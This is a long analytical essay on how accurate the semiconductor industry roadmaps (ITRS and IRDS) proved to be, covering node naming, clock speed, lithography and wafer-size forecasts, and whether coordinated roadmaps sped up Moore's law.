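All the feature sizes above depend on which part of the chip one measures. In the glossary to the ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999), the technology node is tied to the smallest feature printed. For dynamic memory the editors used the half-pitch of the metal lines, and for processors the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. By 2003 the two had moved well apart. The ITRS tables list these dimensions for chips in production that year:

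| Dimension in 2003 | Nanometres |
|---|---|
| Half-pitch of memory chips | 100 |
| Half-pitch of the first metal layer in processors | 120 |
| Processor gate as printed | 65 |
| Processor gate after processing | 45 |

In 2003, several processor makers announced "90-nanometre" manufacturing, apparently beating another of the roadmap's dates by a year. But the half-pitch of the first metal layer in those chips was 110 to 120 nanometres. The manufacturers told the roadmap's editors that the label was an average of the half-pitch and the printed gate length. For example, a half-pitch of 115 nanometres and a gate length of 65 average to 90.

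The same chips were therefore a year early by node name, had not yet reached 90 nanometres by half-pitch, and were well below 90 nanometres by gate length. All three could be true without any misreporting. The editors responded by labelling their own columns "hp90", "hp65" and so on, with "hp" for half-pitch. Companies kept their node names, and the number in the name continued to fall to about 0.7 times its previous value with each generation, whatever happened to the chips' dimensions.

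By the 2020s the gap between a process's label and its half-pitch had become very large. The IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2020 Edition* (2020) is the present form of the roadmap and continues the national roadmaps and the ITRS. The IRDS's 2021 update projected that a process labelled 2.1 nanometres would have transistor gates spaced 45 nanometres apart and metal lines spaced 20 nanometres apart, giving a half-pitch of 10 nanometres, about five times the label.

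The choice of dimension can change the verdict on a roadmap. If the 1992 schedule had continued beyond 2007 at the same pace, with features halving in size every six years, it would have reached 10 nanometres in about 2027 and 2 nanometres in about 2041. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, started volume production of its "2-nanometre" process at the end of 2025. Judged by its name, that process is about 15 years ahead of the 1992 pace, but judged by its metal lines it is only about two years ahead, if those lines are close to the IRDS projection. A claim that the industry met or beat a roadmap therefore means little unless it specifies the dimension, and a node label is the worst choice because companies choose the number themselves.

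### When transistors would stop shrinking

The last ITRS, the 2015 edition, forecast an end to the shrinking of transistors, which all the earlier editions had expected to continue. According to *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016), it predicted that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it economically viable to make transistors smaller, though they would probably still fit more on a chip by stacking them in layers. *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) presented this as the industry recognising that Moore's law was about to die. That goes further than the forecast, because Moore's law concerns the number of components, not their size.

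Manufacturers continued to shrink transistors after 2021. TSMC began volume production of a 3-nanometre process in 2022 and a 2-nanometre process in 2025, and both put more transistors on the same area. Higher density alone doesn't refute the forecast, because designers can also increase density by rearranging circuits. The distance between neighbouring gates is better evidence, and by Intel's own figures it fell from 60 nanometres in its 2021 process to 50 in its 2023 successor. By that measure, the forecast put the end of shrinking at least two years too early, and the final error is still unknown.

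The forecast was still partly right, because shrinking had slowed considerably even though it had not stopped. The reduction from 60 to 50 nanometres is a factor of 0.83, well short of the 0.7 that used to define a generation. The 2022 edition of the IRDS forecast that the basic dimensions would level off around 2028, with later gains in density coming mainly from stacked layers. The 2015 forecast was much the same, and it had also put the end of shrinking six years away.

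## Clock speed and new manufacturing methods: dates that were missed

The chip roadmaps were usually within a year or two on feature size, but they were far off on how fast chips would run. A processor works in steps paced by an electrical clock, and its clock frequency is the number of steps per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. The 2001 edition of the ITRS projected that the frequency would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Ordinary processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz in 2010 and at little more than 4 GHz in 2016.

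For about thirty years, clock speeds had risen as chip features shrank, so readers in 2001 had no obvious reason to trust the table's forecast for one less than its forecast for the other.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor so that it became faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to

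C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge that has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The table shows what happens when every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its previous size, first with the voltage reduced in step and then with the voltage unchanged.

| Change per generation | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
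| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2.04 |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation puts twice as many transistors on the same area and runs them 43 percent faster, with no extra heat. Without Dennard scaling, the same gains double the heat per unit of area every generation.

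Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. To lower the supply voltage, designers therefore have to lower the threshold too, but a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. Each reduction of about a tenth of a volt in the threshold increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Dennard's group noted in 1974 that making the transistor smaller doesn't change that ratio, but for decades the leak was too small to matter. A second leak later appeared in the insulating layer under the gate. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review of the obstacles to faster computing, reports that this layer had become only several atoms thick.

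Engineers could still get more speed by raising the voltage, but power rises with the square of the voltage, as Naffziger (2006) noted in a talk on processor design. Uneven manufacturing made things worse because the slowest transistors on a chip limit its speed, while the smallest determine how much it leaks. In Naffziger's data, top speed varied by 25 percent and leakage varied more than threefold.

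The 2001 edition forecast that the supply voltage of fast processors would drop below 1 volt in 2005 and reach 0.4 volts in 2016. According to EE Journal's *The Road Ahead*, the 2008 update delayed the drop below 1 volt by about five years, to 2020, which implies a date of about 2015 in the 2007 edition. The forecast date therefore slipped 15 years between 2001 and 2008, or more than two years per calendar year.

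The clock forecast depended on this voltage forecast. Lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.4 volts would have cut the energy used each time a transistor switched by a factor of 7.6, which would have offset less than half of the planned 17-fold rise in frequency.

### From 17 percent a year to 4 percent

Up to the 2000 edition, the roadmap's model doubled the clock frequency with every generation. A factor of about 1.4 came from faster transistors, and another 1.4 came from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps. The 2001 editors saw that the second source was running out, because each extra step adds some overhead and a clock pulse can't be arbitrarily short. In their table, frequency grows by about 32 percent a year until 2005 and then by about 17 percent, the rate at which they expected transistors to improve.

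This was a large correction. Slides by Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap's design chapters, compare the new model with older scenarios, including one in which frequency doubled every two years. At that pace, 1.7 GHz in 2001 would have become about 38 GHz in 2010. The experts' forecast for 2010 in the 2001 table was less than a third of that, which was closer than the trend but still too high by a factor of about three.

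Company executives were more optimistic. In April 2002, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, expected clock speeds of 30 GHz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014).

The 2007 edition of the ITRS started its clock speed projection at 4.7 GHz in 2007 and cut the projected growth rate from about 17 percent to about 8 percent. The 2011 edition cut the rate again, to 4 percent, and lowered the starting point to 3.6 GHz in 2010.

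| Edition | Growth per year | 2010 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 17% after 2005 | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz | Beyond the table |
| 2007 | 8% | 5.9 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 14.3 GHz |
| 2011 | 4% | 3.6 GHz | 4.6 GHz | 5.8 GHz |

Over the 15 years of a roadmap, a clock frequency of 4.7 GHz would grow to 51 GHz at the rate before the cut (17.2 percent a year, unrounded), a factor of 1.172¹⁵, or about 10.8. At 8 percent it would grow to 15 GHz, a factor of about 3.2, and at 4 percent to 8.5 GHz, a factor of 1.8.

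The 2001 table was accurate at first. It gives 4.0 GHz for 2004, and in November of that year Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor. But Markov reports that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor that same year because it would have needed awkward cooling. The 2005 edition still kept the old growth rate, so the roadmap took three years to reflect a change that its best-informed readers had already seen.

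Markov compares the 10 GHz that the roadmap first predicted for the 45-nanometre generation with the 3 to 4 GHz seen in practice. How many years late the forecasts were depends on which processors are counted. The 2001 edition gives 5.2 GHz for 2005. An IBM mainframe reached that speed in 2010, five years late, and ordinary desktop processors passed it only in 2020, in short bursts. No processor on sale in 2026 runs at the 11.5 GHz predicted for 2010, so that forecast is at least 16 years late.

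The 2011 figures have held up well. In 2022 Intel released a desktop processor that could briefly run two cores at 5.8 GHz, the value in the table, although its sustained speed was lower. By 2011 the editors were in effect extending the slow trend of the preceding years.

Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Two cores that each run at 80 percent of the original speed and voltage together use about 1.02 times the original power (2 × 0.8³) and can do up to 1.6 times the work. This helps only when a program can divide its work between them. The switch to multiple cores made the roadmap's clock speed line much less important.

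### Forecasts, targets and the missing power limit

People in the industry knew about the heat problem before 2001. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Fred Pollack, then director of Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart in 1999 that compared the power density of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

The 2001 editors also knew about the power problem. They wrote that within 15 years fast processors would exceed the power their packages could handle by a factor of 25. The table of allowable power gives 288 watts for 2016, so the forecast, taken literally, implied a chip that drew about 7 kilowatts. The editors kept the frequency in the table and left chip designers to close the gap, saying that "design technology must achieve power limits".

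The editors were also slow to list total power among the reasons for slower clocks. A researcher who compared the editions found three reasons in 2001 and four in both 2003 and 2005. The limit on a chip's total power first appeared in 2007, when the editors noted that processors had settled at about 120 watts. One of the earlier reasons did concern heat, but only as an argument against dividing the work into very short steps. The delay is hard to explain because, in 2007 at least, a single working group supplied the ITRS's models of both clock frequency and power.

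The researcher then asked several people in the industry whether the 2007 cut showed that earlier forecasts had failed, or only that the industry had given up on ambitious targets. Most replied by explaining the physics. Dennard declined to judge between wishful thinking and hard facts, and added that those who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

Dennard's remark supports the view that the figures were sensible targets. A supplier that prepares for a slowdown that never comes loses the market to its competitors, so planning for a fast schedule can make sense even if the schedule will probably slip. The 2001 editors described their tables as a challenge to the industry and listed power management among the most difficult problems.

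The editors' reasons for revising the numbers are evidence against this defence. They attributed the 2007 cut to the recent slowing of clock speeds and a ceiling of 200 watts per chip. If the numbers had been targets set regardless of their chances, rather than forecasts, the editors would have had no need to lower them when progress slowed.

An unrealistic clock target could also mislead other working groups. In 2011 the group responsible for transistors was still planning to make them 13 percent faster each year, although the designers now expected clock speeds to rise by 4 percent a year. The editors proposed lowering the transistor target to 8 percent, partly to avoid pushing manufacturing technology too fast. The defence did not help readers who wanted to know when 10 GHz would arrive.

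### Insulators between the wires

Clock speed depended on improving existing transistors. Other entries in the tables required materials or machines that nobody had yet used in a factory.

The new manufacturing methods included better insulators for the wiring. The time a signal takes to travel along a wire on a chip grows with the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Thinner wires have more resistance, and packing them closer together raises their capacitance. An insulator with a lower dielectric constant (k) reduces the capacitance. The constant is 1 for a vacuum and about 4 for silicon dioxide, the glass that chip makers had always used. The 2001 roadmap projected that manufacturers would adopt materials with progressively lower values, in the range of 2 to 3.

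The usual way to lower k is to make the material less dense, often by filling it with tiny pores. But porous films are weak, and they have to survive polishing, etching and the attachment of the chip to its package. They also tend to absorb moisture and chemicals during these steps. The 2001 edition lists several of these problems, including the strength of the film under the package and the difficulty of measuring pores.

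In slides for a press conference in Japan, the ITRS (2007) announced a slower schedule for low-k insulators, now based on materials that were realistic for manufacturing. This implies that the earlier schedule relied on materials that were not realistic. The whole schedule slowed, so no single date measures the delay.

A harsher judgement comes from what seems to be an unsigned reader's comment on a Semiconductor Digest article about the 2013 edition. The writer, who had worked on two of the candidate materials, calls 15 years of low-k projections "completely unrealistic" and guesses that the industry wasted over a billion dollars on materials that could never have worked. The writer also says that almost no chemists or materials scientists helped write the numbers. The comment is weak evidence because its author is anonymous and has an evident grievance, but it agrees with the direction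 of the 2007 revision.

Manufacturers adopted low-k materials, but progress slowed at k values around 2.5. In 2014 Intel began leaving air gaps between some of the wires instead.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

In lithography, shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. From the early 2000s, the most advanced machines used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Lenses absorb light at that wavelength, so EUV machines must focus it with mirrors.

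The 2001 editors wrote that printing with ordinary optics would fall short from the 45-nanometre generation, which they expected in 2010, and that the industry would need a successor by then. They named EUV and an electron-beam method as candidates. By 2011, the lithography group's consensus was that a successor would arrive in 2013 for memory and 2015 for processors.

| New method | 2001 edition | 2009 edition | 2011 edition | First production |
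|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV for processors and other logic | 2010 | – | 2015 | 2018 |
| EUV for dynamic memory | 2010 | – | 2013 | 2020 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2013 | 2014 to 2016 | 2015 to 2016 | Not by 2026 |

In 2011 the editors attributed the delay to light sources that were too weak, light-sensitive coatings that were too slow, and the difficulty of making masks (the plates that carry the pattern) flat and free of defects. Samsung began producing logic chips with EUV in 2018 and memory in 2020. The first use came eight years later than the 2001 edition forecast, after 17 years instead of nine, a waiting-time ratio of 1.9. Compared with the 2011 forecasts, logic was three years late and memory seven, although the memory forecast was for only two years ahead.

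Extrapolating the slippage would have worked well for logic. The forecast date had slipped five years over ten years, a slippage of 0.5. If that rate continued, the nine-year wait forecast in 2001 would become 9/(1 − 0.5), or 18 years, which gives 2019, one year after the actual date. The same calculation for memory gives 2014, six years too early, so the success for logic may be luck.

The features that EUV was supposed to make possible arrived without it. Markov cites a standard rule of optics under which 193-nanometre light should not print anything smaller than about 69 nanometres. Engineers got round this limit by lighting the mask at an angle and distorting its pattern so that the blurred image came out right. Later they also split dense patterns into two or more exposures. Markov reports that chipmakers used the same lasers for every generation from 45 nanometres to 22, and then for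 14.

The 2011 roadmap estimated that the workaround, exposing a layer twice, would almost double the cost of lithography. A processor needed 25 masks in 2001. A model that the consultancy IC Knowledge built for the 2011 edition projected a peak of 65 masks if EUV came in 2015 and nearly 80 if it came in 2017.

The editors expected EUV too early partly because they underestimated how long the older method would remain usable. As long as engineers could keep extending 193-nanometre lithography, chipmakers did not have to buy unfinished EUV machines. Others had made the same mistake earlier. Semiconductor Engineering mentions announcements of the end of optical lithography from 1977 and 1986.

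### The 450-millimetre wafer

A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so it holds more than twice as many chips. The 2001 editors forecast high-volume use around 2013, 12 years after the move to 300 millimetres. They also wrote that it was "far from clear" whether the usual way of growing silicon crystals would be economical at that size.

Allan (2010), in a presentation on the 2009 edition, gives 2012 for pilot lines and 2014 to 2016 for production. The 2011 edition narrowed production to 2015 or 2016. The midpoint of the production range slipped by only about a quarter of a year per calendar year, so it looked like the more dependable of the two dates. Progress toward production was less steady than this small slip suggested. An industry consortium had planned to run a pilot line in 2012, but by 2011 its members had reduced this to equipment demonstrations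 and left the pilot lines to individual companies.

There was serious money behind the plan. In 2011 Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and IBM announced a joint programme of 4.4 billion dollars. But the savings were doubtful. In 2007 another industry group had concluded that chip makers needed to cut costs by 30 percent to stay on their historical path, and that only larger wafers could achieve it. By 2014, Semiconductor Engineering reports, about 80 percent of the cost of a wafer came from machines that work through it area by area. Such a machine takes 2.25 times as long on a wafer 2.25 times as large. If only the other 20 percent is spread over more chips, the cost per unit of area falls to

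0.8 + 0.2/2.25 = 0.89

which is a saving of 11 percent, about a third of what the plan required.

The consortium wound down its work in the second half of the 2010s, and nobody has produced chips on 450-millimetre wafers since. The 2001 forecast is off by at least 13 years and will probably never come true. Nobody could have predicted this from the slippage, because calculating a delay means assuming that the milestone will eventually arrive.

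### Cells that the plan needed

The 2001 roadmap's editors dated the 450-millimetre wafer, an untried technology, by when the industry would need it. They did not expect it "to be required until 2013", but wrote that it would have to come sooner if other ways of cutting costs fell behind.

The editors produced the other entries in much the same way. As in 1992, they started from a trend, such as cost per transistor or chip speed, and filled in whatever value would continue it, without anyone needing to know how to achieve that value. In the printed table, only its colour distinguished it from the other numbers in its row.

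The division into working groups made this easier, because each group could leave part of its problem to another. The 2001 design chapter calls this the "sharing of red bricks", after the red cells in the tables, and argues that a problem with no solution in one speciality may have one in another. That is sometimes true, as with the multiple exposures that replaced EUV. But the manufacturing groups left a 25-fold excess of power to the designers, who had no solution either.

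Markov offers a similar explanation, that such forecasts assume solutions "long before they were developed and validated" and overlook important limits. Markov's other example is a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast 50 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit prototype in 2017, five years late.

### Whether red cells missed more often

If the colours were informative, values without a known solution should have missed their dates more often than the rest. The table below lists seven milestones from the 2001 edition, not all marked red, that needed solutions manufacturers did not yet have in production.

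| Milestone | Date in 2001 edition | First production | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm half-pitch in memory | 2007 | 2007 | 0 |
| Metal gates in fast processors | About 2007 | 2007 | 0 |
| High-k insulator under the gate | About 2005 | 2007 | +2 years |
| Transistors with several gates | About 2007 | 2011 | +4 years |
| Successor to optical lithography | 2010 | 2018 | +8 years |
| 450 mm wafers | 2013 | Not by 2026 | At least +13 years |
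| 11.5 GHz clock | 2010 | Not by 2026 | At least +16 years |

The median error is four years. Of two milestones for which manufacturers already had a solution, the 130-nanometre half-pitch was one year late and the 300-millimetre wafer was on time. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is not fair. Clock speed and the 450-millimetre wafer are well known because they failed. They were also forecast nine and twelve years ahead, while the two milestones with known solutions were due immediately. Red cells are concentrated in the later columns of every edition, where errors tend to be larger whatever the colour. A proper test would compare red and white cells with the same horizon, but a table that looks 15 years ahead has few white cells in its last columns.

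The record on feature size also shows that the industry could meet a target marked with a red cell. In 1999 the editors warned of a "red brick wall" at 100 nanometres that could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they thought the industry might hit it as early as 2003. Memory makers reached about 100 nanometres in 2003 and kept shrinking features without a pause.

The difference between the accurate forecasts and the worst misses seems to be whether engineers had more than one way to reach the target. They could reach a given half-pitch with better masks, repeated exposures or a new light source. Every way of reaching a clock speed of 11.5 GHz ran into the same limit on heat. Larger wafers had to pay for themselves, and chip makers could keep using the old ones if they didn't.

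New methods sometimes arrived earlier than forecast as well. The 2011 edition forecast flash memory with cells stacked in layers for 2016, but Samsung began producing it in 2013. Forecasts for transistors with several gates were first too early and then too late. In 2001 the editors expected them in about 2007, and later editions moved the date to 2015. Intel announced production in 2011, four years after the first date and four years before the revised one.

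## How a shared roadmap can make its own forecast come true

For more than a decade after 1992, chip makers shrank the features on their chips on schedule or ahead of it, and many people in the industry think the schedule itself helped. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely. A forecast date for the next generation of chips can have this effect because the chips arrive only if many companies spend money years in advance, and those companies spend it only if they expect the chips to arrive.

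### Why suppliers need the same date

In the mid-1960s, a large chip maker did nearly everything itself, from materials to packaged chips. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors* (Flamm, 2004) describes how the work then split up. Separate firms took over packaging and testing in the 1960s, and materials and equipment in the 1970s. Later, some companies specialized in designing chips and others in manufacturing them. Only the largest firms still tried to coordinate a whole new generation of chip technology by themselves, which was expensive and also benefited their competitors.

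Research also became divided among organisations. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an essay by the historian Cyrus Mody, describes how Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range work to companies such as IBM. The success of Fairchild and Intel encouraged other chip makers to do the same, and long-range research shifted to equipment makers, universities and research consortia. These organisations depend on one another but can't fully see one another's plans, so they need a common target.

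A company that makes light-sensitive coatings needs years to develop one for a new chip generation, and nobody will buy it until the matching machines and a factory to use them are ready. If the company finishes three years early, its investment earns nothing in the meantime, and if it finishes three years late, a rival has the contracts. It therefore does best to be ready in the same year as everyone else, and every other supplier faces the same problem. A published date solves this problem, even if the year is partly arbitrary, as long as each supplier believes the others are working to it.

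A small model with invented numbers shows how sensitive the decision is. A company depends on ten other suppliers, each of which independently has the same chance of being ready on the date. The company must spend 100 million dollars now. It will earn 200 million if all ten are ready and nothing otherwise.

| Chance that each supplier is ready | Chance that all ten are ready | Expected income |
|---|---|---|
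| 0.99 | 90% | $181 million |
| 0.95 | 60% | $120 million |
| 0.93 | 48% | $97 million |
| 0.80 | 11% | $21 million |

The investment is worth making if each supplier is 95 percent reliable, but it loses money at 93 percent. If the company needs all ten suppliers to deliver and each is 80 percent reliable, the chance that at least one fails is about 89 percent, assuming their failures are independent.

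The other ten companies are making the same calculation. If each expects the others to invest, investing is profitable, so they all invest and the parts are probably ready on time. If each expects the others to hold back, nobody invests and the chips don't appear. Either expectation comes true if enough companies hold it. A roadmap can move an industry from the bad outcome to the good one by giving all the companies the same expectation at the same time, without paying or ordering anyone to invest.

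But setting a date doesn't make the engineering easier. Suppose each supplier has only an 80 percent chance of success even with its best effort. The chance that all ten parts are ready is then 11 percent, so nobody should invest, however much they trust one another. A second, independent attempt at every part would raise each part's chance of success to 96 percent (1 − 0.2²) and the chance that all ten are ready to 66 percent. Chip makers had this kind of backup in lithography. When the extreme-ultraviolet machines weren't ready, they used repeated exposures with the old lasers instead.

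The model overstates the problem in two ways. Real delays tend to happen at the same time, for example in a recession, so all ten suppliers are more likely to be ready at once than multiplying their separate chances suggests. A late part also usually postpones the income rather than eliminating it.

### Fifteen years of warning

The roadmaps also indicated which problems different organisations should work on. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study based on the published editions, describes how the work was divided according to how far off each generation was. Each roadmap covered 15 years, or five generations. Companies were expected to pay for the nearest two themselves, everyone shared the research on the next two, and universities and government laboratories led the work on the last, where many entries had no known solution. The editors avoided naming a preferred solution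 so that they wouldn't bias the search. They assigned no tasks and set no budgets, and nobody was responsible for reaching a milestone.

Kyu's main example is the memory cell, the circuit that stores one bit. In 2001 the ITRS editors saw no way to make the cell that the roadmap required for 2013. Kyu argues that researchers had 12 years' notice that ordinary shrinking would not be enough, so they began looking for alternatives early and found one, a radically different transistor structure, just in time.

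| Edition | Cell area given for 2013, in square micrometres |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 |

If the last row is close to what manufacturers achieved, the 2001 value was only 13 percent too small, which is impressive for a cell that nobody then knew how to make. The rows in between are harder to reconcile with a self-fulfilling forecast. If the roadmap had determined what manufacturers achieved, their results should have followed its latest edition. They did better than the relaxed target of 2003 to 2007, then missed the 2011 target by half, although it was only two years away. This is more consistent with the roadmap giving early warning of a problem than with it controlling the outcome.

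### Rival explanations of Moore's law

The argument about chip roadmaps is part of an older one about Moore's law, which the roadmaps took as their starting point. Moore gave the best-known explanation. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes an interview in which he said that such a trend, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knows a company will fall behind if it leaves the curve. The Computer History Museum's *1965* repeats this explanation as history.

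Schaller reports that Carver Mead, the computer scientist who named Moore's law, said Moore's observation gave people permission to believe that progress would continue. Some of them then did the calculations and found that it could, which persuaded others.

There is good evidence that companies reacted to the trend. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls that the industry did not analyse its pace at first, then noticed the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. He compares silicon to land and says chip makers had always sold it for about a billion dollars an acre. A company that falls behind and uses an older process fits fewer transistors on each acre, so its products cost more and perform worse.

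But the same evidence shows that knowing about a forecast can also lead companies to prove it wrong. Moore writes that once companies recognised that a new generation came every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. If every company tries to beat a published date, publishing it makes progress faster and the forecast less accurate. This happened to the feature sizes in the 1994 roadmap.

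Belief in the law also can't explain the early years. Components per chip doubled every year or so from 1959, before Moore had published anything, and Moore later doubted that anyone in 1975 was planning a business around the law. Competition could enforce the pace without a roadmap. In the early 1980s, most American companies were late with 64-kilobit memory because they tried ambitious new techniques. Japanese companies extended their previous designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. If American firms had had the market to themselves, their delay might have held back the whole generation of chips.

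The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. As Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum, Brock means that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain the law because it helped them coordinate. Brock was arguing against writers such as Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, who think the trend comes from the materials themselves and that people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. Brock is surely right that the trend would have stopped if nobody had paid to continue it.

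The comparison with legislation fails in one respect, because a legislature can repeal a law. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports repeated calls within the industry for a slower cycle, since each generation required so much investment, but nobody acted on them. A company gains no advantage by slowing down along with its rivals, and may lose a great deal if it slows down alone. Mody allows for this, arguing that even the heads of chip companies are largely locked into Moore's law because they believe their collaborators and competitors are.

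In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) puts less emphasis on cooperation, arguing that Moore used his law as a management tool to drive development at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and outcompete other firms. In this account, Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time. Moore and a few close associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation. Lécuyer concludes that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

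Moore did chair the committee behind the 1992 roadmap, and Intel had its own reasons to want a faster cycle. Flamm (2018) writes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that Intel's manufacturing fell behind after the company left the memory business in 1985. It was three years behind the memory makers in 1991 and one year behind in 1995, and it caught up in 1997 by introducing a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry still took three. If so, the industry's roadmap partly followed a pace that Intel had already set for itself. But Flamm gives much of the credit for the roadmap to SEMATECH and its chief executive, William Spencer, so Lécuyer's emphasis on Intel is open to dispute. The two accounts are compatible if Intel used a process that others also wanted.

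### A law that changed with the facts

The explanations so far all assume that Moore's law was accurate. Mody writes that people continually reformulated it to keep it accurate, and the history of the 1975 revision supports this.

In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he attributed the growth since then to larger chips, smaller components, and clever layouts that wasted less space. The layouts accounted for nearly half of it. Intel was working on a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, whose active areas were already as close together as they could be. Since that left no wasted space to remove, Moore concluded that growth would slow to a doubling every two years. But he expected the old rate to last another five years because Intel had larger versions of the new memory on the way.

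The new memory failed badly. Radioactive particles from the chip's own packaging could wipe out several bits at a time, and Intel introduced no more such products after the first. The slowdown Moore had forecast for 1980 began at once. Under his forecast, the number of components would have grown 32-fold between 1975 and 1980, but it doubled only every two years and grew less than sixfold. From 1980 the actual rate matched the forecast rate, but each later milestone came about five years after the date that Moore's curve gave for it.

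People rarely mention the five extra years, so the usual wording hides the error. They also disagree on the rate. Schaller says Moore revised it to a doubling every 18 months, whereas Moore says two years. People cite doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months, and one of them was likely to fit because the growth they predict over a decade differs by a factor of up to 32. Moore's 1975 chart was also selective, with no entries for 1965 to 1968 because no product from those years came close to what manufacturing allowed.

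This weakens the claim that Moore's law was a remarkable forecast, so there is less need to explain its accuracy as self-fulfilling. But it doesn't explain why progress was so steady for so long. The objection also has less force against the roadmaps, because each edition published values that anyone can check one by one. The roadmaps did not do well on the number of components per chip. Kyu notes that the industry doubled it every two years, not every 18 months as planned.

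### Whether coordination sped up the cycle

SEMATECH began as a consortium to help American chip makers compete with Japan. Under Spencer, it adopted the explicit goal of shortening the time between generations from three years to two, and the industry then moved to a two-year cycle in the second half of the 1990s. In the 2009 paper, Flamm concludes that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded in altering the tempo of innovation", and the 2018 paper says much the same. Flamm knows the history well but is not a complete outsider, having helped as a US official to devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

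Prices changed dramatically at about the same time. These are Flamm's figures, adjusted for quality:

| Average fall in price per year | 1991 to 1995 | 1995 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 40% | 62% |
| Dynamic memory | 8% | 53% |

Only a small part of this came from the faster cycle. Each new generation halves the area of a transistor, and the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant over long periods, so the cost of a transistor halves with each generation. It therefore falls 21 percent a year on a three-year cycle and 29 percent a year on a two-year cycle, well short of the falls in the table. For microprocessors, Flamm attributes about half of the price decline in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and perhaps a sixth to a third of that half, or 8 to 17 percent of the total decline, to the faster cycle. Flamm considers this an underestimate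 because the calculation leaves out other ways that smaller transistors made chips better.

These figures measure what the faster cycle was worth but don't show what caused it. The main evidence for the roadmap's role is that SEMATECH set a goal and the industry then reached it. Flamm accepts that competition was growing around the world and that a faster cycle was a logical response. Intel's effort to catch up is another possible cause. The published dates can't have caused the speedup, at least at first, because the 1994 roadmap still showed a new generation every three years. If coordination helped, it was probably through SEMATECH's joint work with suppliers, and the table of dates was only a part of that.

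Memory chips may not even have improved faster. In the 2004 talk, Flamm reported that the number of bits per unit of area grew 42 percent a year from 1976 to 1994, but only 37 percent a year from 1996 to 1999, when the cycle was supposed to have sped up. He warned that the data might not cover the most advanced manufacturers. Slow progress in packing memory cells could also explain the figures, even though features were shrinking faster.

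Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about 300 million dollars a year, which suggests that the companies saved money by sharing results instead of duplicating work. The estimate concerns the consortium rather than the roadmap, and it doesn't show that anything arrived earlier.

Later editions provide a rough test of whether the published dates themselves mattered. From 1997 the editors repeatedly forecast a return to the three-year cycle. If publication set the pace, the whole industry should have slowed down as forecast. Memory makers did slow to about the forecast pace after 2001, but Intel continued to introduce a new generation roughly every two years until 2014. This difference suggests that each company's competitive position mattered more than the published dates.

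A proper test would compare the chip industry with a similar one that had no roadmap, but no such industry exists. Flamm writes that in no other global high-technology industry do all the major producers coordinate new manufacturing methods in such detail. One reason is that competition authorities might normally object when rivals agree on the timing of new technology, but a US law from the 1980s gave limited immunity to registered research consortia. The chip industry can still be compared before and after 1992, but too many other things changed in those years to isolate the roadmap's effect. Kyu, who set out to show that the roadmaps had played a significant part, conceded that cause and effect "remains difficult to demonstrate".

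The evidence suggests that a shared schedule made it safer for suppliers to invest, and that some generations would have come later without one. Nobody has shown how much later, and competition would have kept the pace fairly high anyway.

### Why the ITRS ended

The ITRS published its last edition in 2015. Flamm (2018) mentions reports that Intel and other companies had withdrawn around 2012. That date is uncertain, because Flamm also dates the last official roadmap to 2012, although two more editions followed.

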